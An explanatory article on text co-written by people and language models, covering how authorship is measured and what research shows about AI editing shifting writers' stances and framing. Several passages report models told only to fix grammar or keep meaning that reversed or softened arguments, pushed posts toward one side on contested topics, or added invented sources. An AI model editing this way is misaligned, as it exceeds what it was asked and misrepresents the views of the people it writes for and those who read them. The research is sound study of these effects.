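# Mixed human and AI text: what counts as model-written, and whether it passes on a model's framing

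## Mixed-authorship text and why its framing matters

Mixed-authorship text is text whose final wording comes partly from a person and partly from a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Examples include an email that a chatbot tidied up and a report that a chatbot drafted and an employee corrected. Such text raises familiar questions about cheating and copyright, and also about whose opinion it expresses. A model that rewrites a sentence can change how strongly the sentence argues for something, and readers who see a person's name on the text will usually assume it gives that person's view.

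More Americans are using AI to write. In YouGov's survey *Who uses AI to write?*, the share who never do so has fallen to 51%, from 60% in August 2025, and the share who do so at least weekly has risen from 12% to 17%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user supplied. That count includes translations and summaries, so the share of plain editing is smaller. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages in the year to July 2025, but total traffic grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests still rose steeply. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than one billion ChatGPT users and still listed writing among the leading uses.

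### How a language model gets its habits

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. To produce text, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Chatterji and colleagues outline the two stages in which developers usually train such a model. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. This body of text, much of it from the web, is called the pretraining corpus. After this stage, the model can continue an angry forum post as readily as a legal notice.

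Post-training narrows that range. Developers give the model sample questions with good answers to imitate, then have it produce its own answers and reinforce the ones that score well. The score often comes from a second model, commonly one trained to predict which of two answers to the same question people will prefer. Training the first model on these predicted preferences is called preference tuning. If the people comparing answers tend to pick polite, orderly, thorough ones, the tuned model will write that way on every subject, including subjects they never looked at. The developer's rules about harmful or sensitive requests also shape the output.

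A model therefore comes out of training with habits of wording, such as recurring words and sentence shapes, and habits of stance. When asked about a contested issue, it may regularly take one side or regularly decline to take any. "Stance" here means a regularity in the model's output, whether or not software can hold opinions. These regularities differ little between companies' models. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) prompted models from several developers for statements on contested topics and found that the opinions in the answers were largely similar, perhaps because the developers had trained on overlapping internet text. Human editors have habits too, but each works on the copy of a few dozen writers, while a handful of language models now work on the copy of hundreds of millions.

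### Three routes to mixed text

In AI polishing, a person writes a draft and a model corrects or rewrites it. For example, a parent might write an angry email to a school about a cancelled bus, ask a chatbot to make it more professional, and send the result. In an August 2025 YouGov survey of Americans, 48% of those who used AI for writing said they had it revise particular sentences or phrases, and 33% said they had it revise entire documents.

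An inline suggestion is a continuation that a model offers while a person is typing, which the person can accept, change or ignore. For example, someone begins a message to the neighbours with "The new parking rules are", and the mail program suggests "a step in the right direction" in grey. Pressing Tab adds those words to the message. Without the suggestion, the person might have called the rules "fine" or complained about them.

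In post-editing, a person revises a draft written by a model. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot for a reference for a departing colleague, then correct the dates, cut a paragraph of praise and add a story about a difficult client. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) traces the term to machine translation, where people have long revised machine drafts to get better translations faster. In the 2025 poll, 18% of those who wrote with AI had it produce whole documents that they then edited. Another 8% sent such documents unedited, so the wording was entirely the model's.

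Real documents often combine human and AI contributions in more than one way. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked. Some participants took ideas from it, some wrote an opening paragraph and had the model finish the essay, and some finished the essay themselves and asked for a critique. Twelve of the 55 would not let it generate any of their essay. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes how people now use AI at every stage from planning and information gathering through to reviewing. A student who gets an outline from a chatbot and then writes every sentence alone has produced human text by any test of wording, though the model may have chosen the points and their order.

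### Stance, framing and hedging

A text's stance is the position it expresses on a question (for, against or neutral) and how strongly it expresses it. For example, this sentence from an imaginary letter to a local newspaper is firmly in favour of closing a street to cars: "The council should close Mill Street to cars, because drivers hit nine pedestrians there last year."

Hedging is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may", "some argue" or "it depends". A hedged version of the letter might read: "Some argue that the council should close Mill Street to cars, because drivers hit nine pedestrians there last year." The proposal and the evidence are the same, but the writer no longer endorses the proposal, so a reader could fairly call the sentence neutral. Hedging and stance are therefore hard to separate in practice, because enough hedging turns support into neutrality.

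Framing is the choice of what a text stresses, leaves out and treats as normal, and it can change a text's message without changing its facts. Here is the letter again with a different frame: "The council should close Mill Street to cars, because nine accidents happened there last year." The writer supports the closure as firmly as before and describes the same nine events, but no longer mentions the drivers or the people they hit. The accidents now seem to be a problem with the street, so a reader might think of better lighting before thinking of fewer cars. No fact-checker would object to the change, and a program that only sorted sentences into "for" and "against" would miss it.

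A single edit can change all of these at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues open with an imagined user who drafts a social media post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user clicks a button labelled "Improve my post", and the model returns an exclamation that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and promises a revolution in education for every student. The edit removes the hedge "might", turns mild support into a call to embrace AI, and widens the frame from a useful tool to a transformation of schooling. The user finds the new version more engaging and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

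### Why a model's stance in human text might matter

Councils read residents' letters, journalists read comments, and voters read friends' posts partly to find out what other people think. Suppose many residents ran their letters about Mill Street through the same chatbot, and each letter came out a little firmer in the same direction. The council would then see more conviction than the residents have, and checking that the letters came from real people would not reveal the problem, because real residents did send them.

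The same text also reaches language models through their training data. Developers build pretraining corpora largely from the web, and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 10,000 webpages the Pew Research Center collected in July 2026, one in ten showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. A language model learns what people value, and how strongly, largely from what people have written. If some of that writing carries the stances of earlier models under human names, the next model learns those stances as part of "human values". Removing pure chatbot output from the corpus would not solve this, since the texts in question have human authors and may look human. Abdulhai and colleagues connect their results to a wider worry about cultural "lock-in", in which the outputs of generative models reinforce the models' existing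 leanings over time. That hypothesis involves several steps, and evidence for one does not establish the rest.

### The case that the text is still the writer's

There is a good argument that the text is still the writer's own. The person chose to use the tool, read the result, was free to change any word, and signed it. Voters hold politicians to speeches that someone else drafted, and readers attribute a chief executive's letter to the executive, even if an assistant typed it. *Project Rachel* (2025), a paper on whether an AI can become a scholarly author, similarly says that people who use software to refine, expand or polish their own ideas keep intellectual ownership throughout, and contrasts this with text that a system produces with minimal human intervention. A rewrite can even bring a text closer to its author's view. Someone writing in a second language may write "maybe good" because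 they lack the words for firm support, and a model can supply those words.

Writers also seem to keep AI out of the parts they care about. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* describes earlier research in which writers whose main contribution was content tended to plan without AI and let it help put their ideas into words. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of Americans in which 49% of chatbot users said AI had improved their written communication and 6% said it had made it worse.

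The strength of this argument depends on whether people notice what changed before they sign. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they do, because a writer can easily judge that a text reads better and still miss that it argues something slightly different. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce an edit that changed a student's argument. The student had written in 2021 that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers gave the essay to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and told it to fix the grammar. The output dropped "perhaps", reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence no longer makes sense as an argument. This is a single example, which the researchers picked to illustrate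 the problem, and the prompt also contained an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have invited changes. Still, a student who had asked only for a grammar check would have little reason to reread the conclusion.

Smaller shifts are easier to miss, so Tsirtsis and colleagues focused their main analysis on them. They told nine models to rewrite human-written posts while preserving their voice and meaning, then excluded every rewrite that landed on the opposite side of the issue, because a user would be unlikely to share it. A writer might plausibly have approved the remaining rewrites, but across most topics and models they still leaned consistently in one direction.

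The signature argument is about whether an individual stands behind a text. Someone who wants to know what a population thinks, or who is assembling a corpus to learn from, has a different question. A thousand writers could each read a slightly firmer version of their post and honestly approve it, yet the posts together would still overstate how firmly those people felt when they started writing. Both sides can therefore be right about the same texts. A signature also may not always mean endorsement. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that named an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs.

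### Wording, stance and belief

Much of the confusion about mixed text comes from treating three questions as one: whether the wording is the model's, whether the stance is the model's, and whether the writer's belief has changed.

A model's share of the words in a text, however it is measured, is a poor guide to its share of the opinion. A model can replace most of the words in a complaint and leave the demand exactly as firm as it was, so that the wording is largely the model's but the stance is still the writer's. It can also make a writer's position firmer by deleting only the word "perhaps".

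A writer's beliefs are even harder to establish, because the text may not reveal them. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays that stayed neutral on whether money leads to happiness were nearly 70% more common among participants who used the model extensively. This finding concerns the stance of the essays, and a participant may have handed in a neutral essay while still thinking that money helps a good deal. Participants without much of a view may also have been the ones who left the writing to the chatbot, since the researchers assigned access to it at random but let each person decide how much to use it.

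*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites research in which biased models influenced users' opinions as well as the text they produced. Researchers can show an effect on the text by comparing drafts, or by comparing essays written with and without a model. An effect on belief has to be measured separately, usually by asking the writers about their views after they finish and comparing their answers with those of people who wrote without the model. A model can also affect someone's beliefs when the text shows no trace of it, as when a person discusses an issue with a chatbot in the evening and writes about it alone the next morning.

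## What counts as model-written

A newspaper that refuses "AI-written" letters has to decide what the phrase covers. It could mean that a model produced most of the words, that a model came up with the claims, that the letter would have argued something else without a model, or that no person has read the letter and vouches for it. A letter can be AI-written by one of these definitions but not by another. The answer also depends on whether the writer had a model polish a draft, accepted its suggestions while typing, or edited text from a chatbot.

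### The share of words

Counting words is the most obvious test. It is easiest to apply to a polished text, because the person's draft exists to compare it with. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, do this with the edit ratio, which is the word-level Levenshtein distance between the two versions divided by the length of the longer one. That distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. A ratio of 0 means nothing changed.

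This imaginary 20-word draft has two grammar mistakes: "The council should close the road to cars because it have killed three children and no other measure have worked." A model could edit it lightly or paraphrase the whole sentence as "Councillors ought to ban cars from this street, since it has killed three children and nothing else has helped."

| Edit to the draft | Changes | Edit ratio | Recommendation |
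|---|---|---|---|
| "have" becomes "has", twice | 2 replacements | 2/20 = 0.10 | Same |
| "should" becomes "could" | 1 replacement | 1/20 = 0.05 | Now only an option |
| Full paraphrase | 14 replacements, 1 deletion | 15/20 = 0.75 | Same |

The smallest edit is the only one that changes what the writer wants. Word order can also push the ratio up. Suppose the model moves the reason to the front of the corrected sentence: "Because it has killed three children and no other measure has worked, the council should close the road to cars." Every word is the same, but the shortest way to make the change is to delete eight words from the front and insert them at the end, so the ratio is 16/20, or 0.80. A small edit can therefore change the writer's stance while a large one leaves it intact. The ratio also doesn't show where the editing happened. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIXDETECT*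 that light changes throughout a text can add up to the same total as a heavy rewrite of one passage.

The ratio is harder to apply to the other two routes. When someone accepts "a step in the right direction" from a mail program, there is no earlier version of the sentence to compare, so an investigator would need a keystroke log to count the accepted words. In post-editing, the model writes the first version. If a manager corrects a chatbot's draft of a reference letter, a high ratio between the draft and the final letter means that more of the wording is human.

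Shan and colleagues assign fully generated text a ratio of 1 by convention, because it has no human original. Their results are evidence against reading the ratio as a scale from human to machine writing, with half-edited text at the midpoint. Generated text spreads its word use more evenly than human writing does, while AI-edited text spreads it slightly less evenly than the human originals.

### The source of the claims

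*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay after a model has proposed its central thesis, and another who dictates every goal over a hundred turns of conversation and uses the model as a typist. Counting words would classify the first essay as human-written and the second as model-written, but most teachers would say the reverse.

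The researchers built CoTrace to find out who decides what in practice. The program uses language models to trace each requirement in a conversation back to whoever introduced it. A requirement is the smallest condition that the finished work can meet or miss, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. In 638 conversations with chatbots, 293 of them about writing, the chatbots did 11–26% of the goal-setting, depending on the type of task, and almost all of the execution.

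People mostly set the direction, but models contributed a larger share of the more specific goals. In chats about academic writing, the model introduced about a third of the individual requirements. Models also influenced requirements that users stated themselves. In a small sample of these, the most common kind of influence was the user reacting to something the model had produced. These figures are only a rough guide to where arguments come from, because a requirement is not quite a claim ("keep it under 300 words" expresses no opinion).

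Under this test, a polished email about a cancelled bus counts as the parent's writing unless the model added or dropped a complaint. An inline suggestion is harder to classify. The person chose to write about the parking rules, but the model supplied the evaluation "a step in the right direction". In post-editing, most of the claims will be the model's unless the prompt contained them. When Kim and colleagues simulated conversations using models as both user and assistant, vaguer instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%.

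### What the person would have written alone

The counterfactual test compares a text with what the same person would have written without the model. It comes closest to showing whether a model's framing got into the text, because it disregards help that made no difference to the message. If the parent would have made the same complaint anyway, the stance is the parent's, however many words the model changed. But if the neighbour would have called the parking rules "fine" without the model, the six suggested words they accepted changed the text's stance.

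Nobody can observe what a person would have written without the model. When a model polishes a person's draft, the original draft is the closest evidence, although people who expect a model to tidy up may draft more carelessly. When a person accepts an inline suggestion, they never write the sentence they would have written themselves. In post-editing, where a person revises a model's draft, they may not have formed a view before reading the model's. Researchers can randomly give or deny people a model and compare their essays, but this shows only the model's average effect, not which essays it influenced.

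Some writers apply the test to themselves instead. In *TombWriter* (2026), a five-participant study of a story-writing tool, one participant asked "If not for me, would this exist?" and counted the work as their own if the answer was no. Almost every mixed text passes this test, since chatbots don't write texts that nobody has requested. Passing shows that the person helped cause the text to exist, but the model may still have influenced the opinions in it.

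A more demanding version is whether the writer could have produced something comparable alone. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* calls this replaceability. In its experiment, 727 people in the United States each read one imagined case and judged whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. If the writer could have managed without AI, the odds that participants in the reader's position would call disclosure necessary fell by roughly half. The writer's effort made no significant difference. But replaceability is about competence, and a capable writer could have produced an equally good letter that argued for something else.

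### Who answers for the text

Under the last test, a text is a person's if that person reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Medical journals apply a similar test. According to *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), they require an author to have contributed substantially to the conception or analysis, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the published version and accepted responsibility for all of it. A model could arguably do the first two, but it cannot take responsibility for the work. Under the European Union's AI Act, whether published text needs a label also depends partly on human review and editorial responsibility.

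This test is the easiest to apply because it doesn't require reconstructing who typed what. Under all three routes, the text counts as human-written as long as someone read the result and stands behind it. But the test can't detect a model's influence, because the letter to the council would be properly signed whether it said "should" or "could".

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who contributed what is not enough to determine whether a contribution was legitimate, or who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI does harm. Those answers depend on the obligations and norms of the setting, so a hospital and a fan-fiction site could reasonably reach different verdicts from identical records.

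### Creator and editor

Many AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from a text alone whether a model wrote it, give a yes-or-no answer, but rules about AI often require finer distinctions. For example, some academic conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model, so *SnapJudge* (2026) trains a detector with a separate class for polished text. Other detectors have a single "mixed" class that covers both a person's draft rewritten by a model and a model's draft reworked by a person.

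*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies texts by two roles. The creator supplies the basic elements of a text and their logical order, and the editor controls the wording. Either can be a human or a model, which gives four classes: human-written text (human in both roles), AI-generated text (AI in both), AI-polished human text (human creator, AI editor) and "humanized" AI text (AI creator, human editor). A detector score of "50% AI" could fit either of the last two. The difference matters because academic policies often allow polishing without disclosure but often forbid disguising generated text.

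The RACE detector tries to identify a text's creator from how its argument is arranged. It splits the text into clauses and phrases, labels how each part relates to the others (one elaborates on another, contrasts with it or gives its cause), and analyses the resulting network together with the wording. Some data support this approach and suggest that editing leaves the arrangement mostly intact. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of relations, human texts scored 0.92 against their polished versions and 0.84 against AI-generated texts, while AI texts scored 0.95 against their humanized versions. Polishing does seem to make the arrangement slightly more like that of AI-generated texts, against which polished texts scored 0.89. These gaps are small compared with the variation between individual texts.

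With false alarms held to 1%, RACE identified 83% of texts on average across the four classes. On kinds of writing missing from its training data, it identified between 31% and 76%. Li and colleagues advise against acting on its output without a manual check.

The scheme describes how a text was produced better than a percentage does, but it doesn't show where the text's stance came from. The letter with corrected grammar and the letter that now contains "could" both have a human creator and an AI editor. The manager who honestly corrects a chatbot's reference is in the same class as a student who disguises a generated essay. Inline suggestions fit the scheme worst, because the person and the model may swap roles several times in a sentence.

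### Felt and declared authorship

Writers also have their own sense of whose text it is. *Who Owns the Text?* describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", independent of legal ownership. This feeling can differ from what people declare, as in the "AI ghostwriter effect".

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Draxler and colleagues used GPT-3 to study whether people credit an AI for text it drafted. They had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. Each person wrote one alone, made one by changing up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one from three AI drafts, and accepted one AI draft unchanged. They then posted the cards on a website with an empty field for the author. On a scale from "me" to "AI", participants tended to say that the AI-drafted cards belonged to the AI, and being allowed to edit made no significant difference. Yet for each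 kind of AI-drafted card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author.

In a second experiment, 96 people chose authors from a menu that included the AI. Of these, 71 named the AI and 79 named "Sasha", a human ghostwriter the researchers had invented. Feeling that the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming it as an author. The increase from about a fifth naming the AI in the first experiment to about three-quarters in the second suggests that declared authorship depends heavily on the form people fill in, although the second experiment also had different participants and used only unedited drafts.

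Later work has looked at what makes a text feel like one's own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites experiments in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote than when it edited, and less when it suggested paragraphs than when it suggested sentences. The order of work may also matter. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing assistant for people who answer strangers' posts about mental health. One participant felt most secure writing first and then letting the AI strengthen the reply, and called the effort about "50-50". Two others felt that they were cleaning up after the system. These remarks come from only three people, but they describe feelings about the work that a word count doesn't measure.

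People's sense of authorship is somewhat related to how much of the text came from a model. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot and measured how much of the chatbot's material ended up in the essay, excluding anything that restated the user's own. During the session, 83 participants became less confident that they could do the task alone. Their essays overlapped more with the chatbot's text than the essays of participants whose confidence held steady, and they felt less ownership and control. Losing confidence may have led them to rely on the chatbot, or relying on it may have lowered their confidence.

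A week later, people's accounts are much less reliable. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think up short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and then write a sentence about each, using a chatbot for both steps, one or neither. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and said where the ideas had come from. They were right an estimated 92% of the time when they had done both steps themselves, 64% when the idea was theirs but they had written the sentence with AI, and 38% when the idea came from the AI but they had written the sentence themselves. The only other answer was "on my own", so they claimed about six in ten of those AI ideas as theirs. They had little at stake in these ideas, and people may remember better where a thesis they care about came from. Even so, memory was worst when participants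 had put an AI's idea into their own words, like the student who typed every word, and in that case the wording offers no clue to the idea's source either.

People can also misjudge their share of work they have just finished. After Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own travel-planning chats, the participants lowered their ratings of how much of the execution they had done by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The scores on the screen may have influenced them.

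Writers who know what the AI did may still see no reason to mention it. In the disclosure experiment, participants who imagined themselves as the writer had about 80% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than those who imagined themselves as the reader. The study's coefficients imply that this gap nearly disappears when the writer steered the model closely and is widest when the writer let the model lead, which is when readers most want to know.

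### Which test for which purpose

A teacher wants evidence of what a student can do, so the test for model-written text should depend on the skill being taught. A language class has good reason to count the model's words, while a philosophy class has more reason to trace where the claims came from. Writers seem to divide in a similar way. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research in which academic writers cared about owning the ideas and creative writers about owning the language. Neither measure can determine a grade by itself. Kim and colleagues gave two graduate students the same logs of a student's chats and the same CoTrace analysis. Both graders saw broadly similar AI use, but one gave the work 0 and the other left it at 100.

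Copyright protects the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves, so it depends mostly on the wording and its arrangement. Someone who takes a thesis from a chatbot and writes the essay alone has a stronger claim to copyright than someone who supplies the thesis and has the chatbot write the essay. The philosophy teacher would rank them the other way around. Countries differ in how much human choice the law requires.

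Filtering a pretraining corpus by edit ratio is a reasonable way to keep out a model's vocabulary and sentence shapes, though drafts are rarely available, so the ratio usually has to be estimated by a detector. The filter doesn't reliably preserve people's stances. Any cutoff between 0.10 and 0.75 would discard the faithful paraphrase of the letter to the council and keep the version that says "could". A developer who wants the corpus to record what people think would need to apply the counterfactual test to samples, by collecting drafts and their edited versions on many topics and measuring which way the edits shift the writers' stances.

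Researchers studying influence also need to compare the text with what the writer would have written without the model, preferably using random assignment. Their measure of stance should not depend on how many words changed. They should not use the writer's approval of the final text to decide which texts count, because an edit that the writer noticed and rejected never reaches a reader.

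## What changes when a model polishes a person's draft

When a parent pastes an angry email about a cancelled bus into a chatbot and types "fix the grammar", the model receives a single stretch of text. It usually contains standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, then the parent's request, then the email. The model uses this text to write a new email from the first word to the last, rather than correcting the original in place.

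At most positions, the most likely next word is the one in the draft, so most of the draft stays the same. But post-training can make a more polite or orderly wording more likely at any position. Suppose the parent wrote "your driver left my daughter standing in the rain", which contains no mistake. The model may still change it to "my daughter was left waiting in the rain", which leaves out the driver. One substitution can also lead to several more, because each word affects the ones after it.

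Older grammar software had less freedom than chatbots to change a draft. Karpo and Chernodub (2026) explain in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* that one common type could only choose edits from a fixed list, while another tended to copy its input. Both missed errors but mostly left correct text alone. Besides correcting errors, chatbots swap synonyms and rephrase clauses that had nothing wrong with them, which is called overcorrection. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) traces this to the goal of pretraining, since a fluent sentence is often more probable than a clumsy but correct one.

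Karpo and Chernodub gave seven models sentences from learners' essays and simply asked them to fix all grammar and spelling errors. On one standard test, only about 53% of the edits by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's strongest model, matched corrections made by human annotators. Some of the other edits may also have been reasonable, since a mistake can be corrected in more than one way. Even so, a writer who asks for a grammar check should expect changes unrelated to grammar.

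### Student essays on self-driving cars

Needless rewording matters more if it changes what a text argues. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for such changes in 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece that could run in a local newspaper, then revised the draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same first drafts and comments, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

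The models received one of five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, revise it for grammar, complete it from the first paragraph, or expand it. The first three are closest to polishing.

To compare vocabulary, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two texts' word frequencies differ. It is 0 when both texts use every word in the same proportions and highest when they share no words. It ignores word order, so two texts can score 0 and still mean different things. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476 under the general instruction. GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the students' level, with many essays above 0.7.

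The models also made the essays less personal. Under the general instruction, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used 37–54% more positive emotional words and 24–38% more negative ones.

To look for changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so one can measure how far a revision has moved from its draft. The researchers reduced the coordinates to the two dimensions along which the essays differed most and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were longer,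 pointed largely the same way, and ended in an area with no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude 3.5 Haiku least.

For example, one student argued that tests in Washington, D.C. and four states were proving self-driving cars more dangerous than their convenience was worth. The student concluded that the cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". The student kept both sentences unchanged when revising the essay. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit changed the first to say only that early results "suggest the convenience may not outweigh the risks", and the second to say that the cars "present serious trade-offs" and offer real benefits to certain groups. The edited essay still recommends improving human-driven cars, but it no longer says that self-driving cars would do more harm than good. The grammar edit kept the word "hindrance" but limited the claim to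 "the near term" and added a call for continued testing. Both edits also incorrectly described Washington, D.C. as a state.

Another student concluded that they were wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. GPT-5 mini's general edit kept the wariness but opened the conclusion by supporting the technology's "continued development and careful integration".

### What the instructions really asked for

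These results overstate how much models change a draft when asked only for a light edit. For "minimal" edits, the models had to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits only the length. Vocabulary divergences under this prompt ranged from 0.57 to 0.62, and Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced more of the students' vocabulary than it did under the general prompt.

The grammar prompt came with the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. When Abdulhai and colleagues ran the grammar edits without the comments, the essays' average shift, measured with one embedding model, fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. So about two-thirds of the shift in the "grammar" condition depended on the comments. The researchers had included them to make the revisions more realistic and to restrain the models. Under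 the general instruction, emotional language did increase less with the comments than without them.

A second problem is that an essay can move on the map without changing its meaning, because an embedding reflects tone and formality as well as content. An essay could lose two-thirds of its pronouns and still make the same argument. The map shows the dimensions along which the texts differ most, so a style shared by all the edited essays could produce parallel arrows by itself. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern with a second embedding model, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, but both models could be responding to style.

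The researchers also concluded that the edits pulled essays towards support for self-driving cars. They based this on reading examples, and used automatic stance ratings only for the essays in their separate user study. Not all the examples show this shift. In its general edit of the sceptical essay, GPT-5 mini wrote in the first paragraph that the harms outweigh the benefits, and it made the case more forcefully than the student had.

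### A study that found no change in meaning

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from some of the same essays. They asked models to improve arguments from three collections, including the self-driving car essays, and compared the versions using 57 automatic measures. They looked most closely at a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers usually counted to measure a model's size).

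The two studies found similar changes in wording. Huber and Niklaus found that models used longer words and usually shortened the texts, mainly by merging sentences, although very short arguments grew by about 40%. In the first drafts of the car essays, Llama merged sentences between five and six times per essay on average and seldom added or deleted a whole sentence.

The studies differ on tone. Abdulhai and colleagues counted more positive and more negative words, while Huber and Niklaus found that the average sentiment score fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4% positive, and described the tone as more neutral. Both findings can be true, because extra positive and negative words partly cancel out in a single score.

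Huber and Niklaus concluded that the texts did not change in meaning, but their measures could easily have missed the changes in the sceptical essay. They tracked sentiment, grammaticality, coherence and how deeply the parts of an argument nest inside one another. None of these measures which side the author takes, since an essay can oppose self-driving cars in a positive tone. The researchers also read a sample of ten texts per dataset and reported that Llama refined what was there. However, they noticed that when an original cited sources, the model sometimes added invented ones, which changes the content. Their study is good evidence that a polished essay usually keeps its structure and most of its points, but it provides little evidence about whether the conclusion stays equally firm.

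### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured stance directly. Their main experiment used posts from Twitter (now X) that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against one of six topics: abortion, atheism, feminism, taking climate change seriously, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They asked the nine models to improve each post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Each model rewrote every post 15 times, five for each wording of the request. In a second task, the models turned one-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty, into posts. Abortion appeared in both, so the two tasks covered 13 topics in total.

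The researchers scored the stance of every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five embedding models each compared the text with the average of known supporting texts and the average of known opposing ones, and the score combined their results. The bias, β, is the rewrite's score minus the original's, so a positive β means a shift towards "in favour", whichever side the writer was on. For example, one user wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly", with a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration that advocating for equality "makes me unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a β of 0.261.

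For most combinations of model and topic, the average β differed clearly from zero. It would have been close to zero if the models had only made people's views more emphatic, because supporters' posts would have moved up and opponents' posts down. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, pushed posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism on the sixth. *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the University of Oxford's summary of the study, reports that across the wider set, models pushed posts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

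A model's own stance may leak into its edits. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement beginning "I believe that" on each topic and scored the stance it expressed. These scores correlated moderately with the bias in the edits (r = 0.41), accounting for about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models' own statements were positive, but their edits tended to move posts against it. A developer who checks a model only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss the bias in its edits or get the direction wrong.

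Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that switched sides from their main analysis and counted them separately. They were common on some topics. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that switched sides for Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
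|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gun control (second task) | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty (second task) | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Reversals mostly went in the direction of the bias, so including them did not change the overall conclusions. Excluding them was cautious because it removed the largest shifts. It also means that the main result for Gemma on feminism leaves out most of the posts that opposed feminism.

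### Style or stance

A program that scores stance by resemblance may be reacting to style. If supporters of a cause tend to write warmly and opponents tend to sneer, a rewrite that only removes the sneer will score as more supportive. Gemma's results fit this explanation quite well. It moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a tendency to make everything more upbeat would explain better than political bias. The same tendency could explain the shift against atheism, because an uplifting post about God resembles religious posts. In one case, Gemma turned a garbled tweet denying that Jesus was real into a remark that his story inspires people "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The program scored this at 0.108, or strongly against atheism, though many readers would call it neutral.

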